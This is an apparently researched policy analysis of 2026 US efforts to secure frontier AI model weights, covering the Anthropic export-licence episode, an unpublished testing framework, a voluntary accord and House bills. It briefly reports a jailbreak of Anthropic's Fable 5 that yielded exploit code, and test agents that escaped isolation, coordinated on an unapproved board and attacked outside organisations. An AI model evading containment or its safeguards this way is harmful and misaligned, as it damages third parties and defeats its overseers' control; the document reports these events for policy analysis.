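Suppose a developer submits a model whose weights sit on a server that office laptops can reach. The NSA tests the model, finds it exceptionally good at hacking and designates it as covered. Officials now know that the weights would be very valuable to a foreign spy, but the designation does not entitle them to inspect the server, and the developer does not have to change anything. The NSA could offer to help, and Trump told it to do so in his next directive.

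### The national security memorandum

Trump signed a second directive on 5 June, three days after the order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also revoked and replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had survived the revocations of 2025. The new text has no equivalent of Biden's term "critical technical artifacts" or of his instruction that reviews of foreign investment should consider access to weights.

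Its offer to developers is more specific than anything in the Action Plan. Within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The memorandum lists what the partnerships may include:

- intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems;
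- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies could not do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

These measures would help with real problems. Anthropic had asked for the intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues had seen a need for help with vetting. Joint research might make the highest security levels achievable. The memorandum also names distillation as a threat, two months after the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on American systems. But companies are free to refuse the agencies' help.

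The memorandum does call for "baseline AI security practices" for the "national security enterprise", also within 120 days. That enterprise is defined as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies with a national security role. Selling to these bodies does not by itself make an AI company part of the enterprise. The practices might still apply to developers if agencies copied them into their contracts.

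Another provision requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Those policies include rigorous security measures for the AI that agencies adopt, so an agency could in principle drop a supplier that kept leaving its systems exposed. The memorandum puts more emphasis on the risk that a supplier might disable or change a model that soldiers depend on. A developer could avoid the provision by not selling to these agencies.

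The public text of the memorandum takes the same position as the order, though it may be incomplete, since a classified annex was due by 3 September. Michael Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), describes the two directives as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". That fairly describes the government's growing interest in frontier models, but this interest had not yet led to a rule on how to secure them.

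### The licence demand of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

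Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

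Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every developer.

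The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if they are right, the licence demand denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

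More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions, because defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported that some observers therefore suspected retaliation. The letter contains no direct evidence of this motive, but the secrecy of the process made the suspicion hard to dispel. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was needed, according to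 S&P Global (2026).

### Foreign staff and the partial exemption

The demand also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States. A British engineer in San Francisco without permanent residence, for example, could no longer use the models unless the company obtained a licence. The export rule of January 2025, by contrast, exempted permanent, regular employees of American companies.

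The exclusion of foreign staff was the part of the letter closest to weight security, because it would have reduced the number of insiders who could steal the weights. But nationality is a crude way to decide whom to exclude. The rule would have removed a trusted foreign engineer but not an American colleague with the same access and heavy gambling debts. A security standard would normally limit access to people who need it for their jobs.

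On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the demand. He wrote that a licence was no longer needed to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations on a list, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

The exemption did not mention Fable 5, the safer version. For the next four days, the engineer in San Francisco could, on paper, use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5. Commerce may have thought a short list of organisations would be easier to vet than the general public, but that does not explain why Anthropic's staff could use one version and not the other.

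Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) also reported its return on that date in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more.

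### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic trained a new filter to catch the technique Amazon had found, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's final letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. The company published four commitments of its own:

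- It will give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards "a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers.

The shared standard could eventually cover storage if the companies and officials write that into it. The other commitments cover testing a model and monitoring how people use it. Anthropic did not announce that it had moved its weights, cut the number of people with access to them or accepted an inspection. It may have discussed these steps privately, since Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had satisfied the government.

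The episode concerned misuse through the normal service. Amazon's researchers did not copy any weights, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce reported that anyone else had. Poor server isolation alone would have given Commerce no reason to write this letter, and a developer with a weak filter could have received one even if its weights were well secured.

### The power Commerce used

BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to require a specific company to get a licence for certain transactions, without first adding its product to the Commerce Control List. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters take effect immediately, and the government does not publish them.

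The letter to Anthropic was far broader than usual because it covered every foreign national in every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

- The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
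- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The rule on military intelligence matches the concern about hacking but not the scope of the demand, because the rule names particular countries and the letter also covered Canadians and Japanese. The 2018 act is broader and may have been meant to cover the people the rule did not.

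A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the customer receives answers but the weights stay where they are. BIS stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or code. Companies have relied on that advice since, and it was still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters did not think BIS already had that power.

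The same problem arises with foreign nationals in the United States, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so treating an answer from the model as a release of the model would stretch the term considerably.

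Commerce could reply that access gradually reveals what the weights contain, because customers can use it for distillation. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes work backwards from ordinary software to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing someone the finished program as a deemed export.

The argument against Commerce is strong when applied to customers but weaker when applied to staff. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, and the essay accepts that giving a foreign national such access is probably a release. BIS's legal case was therefore strongest for the few people who could have copied the weights, but most of the disruption came from its claim over customers, who had no such access.

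The letter did not rely on entry 4E091, the 2025 control on weights that BIS had stopped enforcing. For 18 days, Commerce limited who could use two models more strictly than the 2025 rule would have, but did not apply the rule's standards for storing them.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew its export letter a week later, which solved the customer's immediate problem but left Commerce free to make the same claim against another company. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by Rep. Liccardo's office on 18 June, had already warned that the action raised questions for AI developers generally. Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly method, in which BIS would publish the technical features that make a model subject to control so that every developer could check its own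 models.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies' voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them that the government would not publish it.

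The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how the government receives and stores a model could help a thief, but that does not explain why the government could not publish the definitions and each side's general duties.

Details of the framework come from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Models with published weights are exempt, so a developer can avoid the process by publishing its weights, as under the 2025 export rule. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that officials were considering whether to include these models later.

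Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Other companies cannot easily decide whether to join a scheme they have not seen. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot rule out that it includes a term on developers protecting their stored weights. The order did not call for such a term, and no published account mentions one.

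The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare.

### Whether voluntary testing had become licensing

Adam Conner had argued more broadly, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework was "voluntary" in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. His main other example is OpenAI, which introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely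 on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light".

The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the complaint did not come only from his opponents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised the Action Plan for avoiding a compliance exercise, told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that officials were devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process for approving models "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for not hiring experts in advance.

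The administration replied that the order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise licensing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Trump had also not invoked the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to compel reports.

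The administration is right that the order is voluntary in law. A developer may decline to submit a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. But the only developer known to have needed the government's permission was Anthropic, which had cooperated. It had given officials Fable 5 to test, released it with what a source called their approval, and received a licence demand three days later. A company that learned from this would try to satisfy the government at every stage, and OpenAI's delay of about two weeks is consistent with that. The delay is weaker evidence of coercion than the Anthropic case, since OpenAI may also have had commercial or safety reasons to cooperate.

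"Licensing" is in one respect too generous a description, because a normal licensing scheme has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, and developers had none of these in the summer of 2026. Developers may have felt obliged to submit their models, but the pressure does not appear to have extended to how they stored them, since the reported reviews looked at what the models could do and how well their filters worked.

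### An invitation to test and a restriction on transfer

The order and the export letter both responded to models that are good at hacking, but they used very different legal tools. The memorandum of 5 June added an offer of help.

| | Executive Order 14409 | National security memorandum | Export letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| What it does | Invites developers to submit covered models for testing | Offers help against theft and distillation to "willing" companies | Requires a licence to export two models or let foreign nationals use them |
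| Force on developers | None | None, apart from possible contract terms for suppliers | Binding on one company |
| Penalty for refusing | None stated | None for declining help | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Protection for copies | Security terms for the government's access | Baseline practices for government bodies | None published |
| Standard for the developer's own storage | None | None | None published |
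| Position in mid-October 2026 | Framework in use but unpublished | Deadline for partnerships passed on 3 October | Withdrawn on 30 June |

With the letter, Commerce used power it already had to take two models away from hundreds of millions of users in one evening, without a new law or a public hearing. It could have used the same power more narrowly, for example by requiring a licence to move a model's weights abroad and approving only data centres that met a written standard. BIS could have reused the standard in the 2025 rule.

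Export law still would not have helped secure weights on a US server that only Americans could reach. Officials could press a developer to isolate that server, and after June the developer would probably listen, but no rule required it to do so.

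## July to December 2026: incidents, a voluntary accord and bills for mandatory review

In the second half of 2026, the United States still had no federal rule on how developers must store their weights domestically. The White House added a voluntary accord and a new office to follow up on it, and members of Congress introduced bills that would require testing or the reporting of thefts. Much of this activity concerned a different security failure, in which developers lost control of their own AI agents.

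### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, from that summer, also describes Anthropic's models launching attacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments.

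These were failures of containment, not thefts of weights. The agents got into systems that their developers had meant to keep them out of. But an agent that attacks another company's server still runs on weights held on its developer's machines, and none of these accounts reports that anyone copied them. The developer could also end such an attack by switching the agents off, which it cannot do to a stolen copy.

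Some remedies would help with both problems. A thief who takes over a test machine with internet access may be able to use that connection to send out files, including the weights if the machine can read them. The isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues proposed would therefore hinder both the thief and the agent. RAND's limit on output would hinder only the thief, because an agent's attack commands are short enough to fit within it. A developer that isolates its test agents could still leave its weights on a server that office laptops can reach.

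### The accord of 29 September

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, were not among the six companies.

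Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

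The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), which quotes much of the accord's text.

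The outside auditor is the main advance on the 2023 commitments, which left each company to check itself. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore apply very different tests. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives the government a right to see their reports. The Illinois audits, by contrast, will be partly public.

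None of the four layers, as these outlets quote and describe them, mentions model weights, theft or insiders. The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits the July incidents well, but it concerns what a model does to other people's systems, not someone getting into the developer's systems to steal weights. On weight security, the accord promises less than the 2023 commitments, in which companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights.

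An auditor could still come across an exposed server while checking whether test agents can reach the internet. That check would require examining part of the developer's network, and the auditor might notice that office laptops can open the weights file. A company could ask for a thorough review, but it could also limit the auditor to the agents' test environment and still keep every promise in the four layers.

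On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new name does not affect security, but a definition could matter if Congress or an agency used it to decide which models a rule covers.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, the week after he met the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, describes its task as coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, according to Gold's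 *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

Choosing Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, could help developers. Anthropic had wanted better intelligence about foreign attackers since 2025, and those agencies collect it. His office also had a role in the anti-theft partnerships that Trump ordered in June, which were due on 3 October.

The clearest result so far is a timetable for the accord. Officials met representatives of the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for Musk's AI business. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, the White House announced these dates:

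| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

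The milestones have dates, which the original accord's four layers lacked, so it is easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the committees are due to meet to review compliance by the day the minimum standards take effect, so at the first meeting they may have plans to read but few results. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and none of the milestones mentions how companies store weights.

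At the meeting, officials and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were still urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Developers have their own reason to switch, because even the lowest level on RAND's scale includes encryption, and a thief who copies an encrypted file today can keep it until he finds a way to read it.

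### What each bill would require

Several members of the House wanted legal duties to replace or supplement these promises. None of the main bills, as sponsors and reporters describe them, would set a standard for storing weights. The bills differ on whether a developer would have to report a theft and on what the government could demand before a release.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Incident Reporting Act**, the bill that addresses theft most directly. The Commerce Department would designate models capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report "unauthorized access to or theft of model weights" to Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to the sponsor's announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper. They could send an initial report and add details later.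 Commerce could share the information with intelligence agencies and the police.

The bill would close the largest gap in the state laws, which make a theft reportable only if it causes death or injury. A developer that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights would have to tell Commerce within a week. Officials could then warn other developers about the thieves' methods.

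But the seven days run from discovery, so a developer that keeps poor records and never notices the copying would have nothing to report. The reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025 required companies to describe their protections whether or not anything had gone wrong. A law could combine the two duties, so that officials learned about weak protection before a theft and about the theft itself soon afterwards.

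Moran's announcement mentions no penalty for failing to report. It says Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours about the most serious incidents, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously or could seriously endanger public safety. Theft is not one of the examples, although the theft of a dangerous enough model might qualify under the second.

Supporters presented the bill as a light burden. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, praised it for giving the government information "without dictating how companies innovate". That description is fair, since the bill would require companies to report information but not to disconnect an exposed server.

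Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the **American AI Security Act** on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

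The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model after a developer submitted it, and could take 30 more if needed. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Companies had no such protection in the informal reviews of that summer.

Gottheimer argued on 17 November that private testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances, since some tests depend on secret information about weapons. The bill would also cover developers that had chosen not to make an agreement with CAISI. However, the NSA may not have enough specialists to examine every covered model in 30 days, and release by default would be a poor safeguard if the agency often missed that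 deadline.

The review would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account mentions no inspection of the developer's network. The NSA might recommend safer storage for an especially dangerous model, if Commerce's rules allowed it.

The timing of the review is also better suited to preventing misuse than theft. A spy can steal a model as soon as training has produced something useful, which may be months before the developer plans to release it. A developer that used the model only internally might never need a review, depending on how Commerce defined deployment.

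On the same day, Gottheimer announced a second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese models with published weights from government devices. It would do nothing to protect American models.

In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). On 22 October Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. Under the bill, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk. It would also convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to develop voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence.

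NIST would have to begin talking to companies about protecting models within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and to publish the standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for establishing the standards, so NIST could take years to finish and still meet both deadlines. NIST's guidelines on managing misuse risk, which cover model theft, were still a draft two years after it first published them.

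Common standards could help companies recognise suspicious patterns, such as thousands of accounts sending related questions. But even perfect compliance would not stop an intruder from copying an exposed weights file.

The **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, treats the removal of weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Its position on reporting is therefore close to Moran's.

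Its effect on state law could matter as much. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state duties on weights fall into the same three areas, so the clause could stop other states from copying the Illinois audit. A court might have to decide whether the word "new" protects existing laws.

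Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", on 19 November. A state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal act and be overridden if it was weaker. Illinois could then probably keep its audit if the federal act required nothing as strict. Someone would still have to judge which law is more protective when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other covers more kinds of theft.

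An earlier proposal by the same two sponsors, the draft Great American AI Act of June, came closest to examining security itself. It would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluate the security protocols that protect model weights, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it. An evaluation would not oblige developers to change anything, but it could give Congress some of the evidence it needs to decide whether a storage standard is worth its cost.

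### The defence bill and the position in December

Congress put security terms for military AI into its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, and the fiscal 2027 act was an obvious place to extend them. In November, though, the public argument over the new act was about chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills whose language lawmakers wanted to attach to it, all in the context of chip export controls. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely. The roundup mentions no text on guarding weights, although the final bill was still under negotiation.

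The administration was also ready to issue binding rules on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department published an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The department had promised to replace the 2025 export rule, which covered both chips and weights, but the interim rule concerned only computing power.

| Bill | What it would do about weights | Duty on developers | Position in early December 2026 |
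|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require a report of access or theft within seven days of discovery | Reporting | Introduced in the House |
| American AI Security Act | No storage standard reported; NSA reviews capabilities | Testing before release | With the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write standards against distillation | None, since the standards are voluntary | With the House Science Committee |
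| FRONTIER Act | Require a report if someone removes weights, even without an injury | Reporting, among other duties | Trahan rewriting it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill | No weight-security text in accounts of the November talks | None reported for weights | Final text under negotiation |

### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173. They will also hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

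The new majority improves the chances of a binding law, but Democrats cannot pass one alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than Democrats have. Trump can also veto a bill, and he has rejected mandatory licensing. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A narrow bill on reporting thefts, which already has a Republican sponsor, may therefore have a better chance than one mandating review.

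The parties show some signs of agreement. Moran and Whitesides, who each sponsored one of the bills, became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer. It began with more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write legislation and to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it. After a theft, it could press a company for an explanation but could not compel an answer.

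The FRONTIER Act may become stricter and less bipartisan. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would be easier if Democrats controlled the House, but it would leave her with less Republican support in the Senate, where she would need it more.

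Committee politics could slow all of this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Investigations can start sooner than laws can pass. Democrats plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and a committee could use a subpoena to ask a developer how it stores its weights. No federal agency has had a standing duty to ask that since January 2025.

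States may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. If some of those states copy California's law, they too will require developers to follow a published plan, but a state that wanted a fixed standard for storing weights would have to write its own.

### What the President could do without Congress

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by Just Security on 30 November, calls on Washington to treat laboratory security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". It addresses its proposals to the President, who could act before a divided government agrees on a law.

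Former officials gave some support to that view in July, when they told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But giving more responsibility to agencies that are behind will help only if they also get better at the work.

A president can act alone in several ways, but most of them affect developers only when the developers want something from the government. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the spring, stays within those limits. It proposes that the NSA offer to look for threats on the networks of developers and data centres that hold frontier weights, and companies could decline. Agencies would also run a small trial of secure inference, meaning the use of a model to answer questions under advanced protection, to find out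 whether it is feasible and what it costs. The trial would need no new legal power and would provide one of the figures missing from the dispute over mandates.

A compulsory scheme is harder to base on existing law. An article in Lawfare, published before the June order, examined whether a president could require developers to submit models for vetting. It concluded that courts would probably not accept stretching the Communications Act of 1934 or the law on emergency economic powers that far, and that the Defense Production Act was also unlikely to work. A compulsory storage standard would probably meet similar objections, since each of these laws was written for other purposes.

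The measures that developers, think tanks and earlier administrations have put forward divide roughly as follows.

| Measure | Does it need Congress? | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, staff vetting help and NSA threat detection | No, within existing powers and budgets | Developers that accept |
| Security terms in federal contracts and land leases | Mostly not | Companies that want the contract or the land |
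| A renewed duty to report how companies protect weights | Probably not, since Biden used the Defense Production Act for this | Developers above a threshold |
| Security conditions on exporting weights | No | Transfers abroad and releases to foreign nationals |
| A storage standard for private servers in the United States, with fines | Probably, although Lohn thinks CISA may have some power to issue directives | All covered developers |
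| A permanent CAISI with a much larger budget | Yes | Developers that cooperate, unless Congress adds duties |

The reporting duty is the most useful measure that a president could probably restore alone, because it would show officials which servers need attention. But a later president could revoke it in one line, as Trump did. Any funding has to come from Congress. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, some $77 million more than in 2026. The proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-assisted testing and similar work to protect civilian agencies. MeriTalk's account of it includes no money for developers' networks.

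*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence to defend against foreign spies. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such threats, told reporters that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The hiring suggests that the companies take the threat seriously. However, a former CIA officer knows how spies work but no longer has access to new secret reports, which developers have asked the government to provide.

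Developers also accepted more outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI would allow some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, and that Amodei had published a five-part proposal for AI legislation. Embedded evaluators could notice an exposed server more easily than evaluators who only test models, if the company allowed them to look for one.

The administration viewed responsibility differently from Feldman and colleagues. The accord that Trump signed is based on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and it leaves the controls, the choice of auditor and the board's review to the companies. Under that approach, the government can offer help, but the company decides whether to isolate the server.
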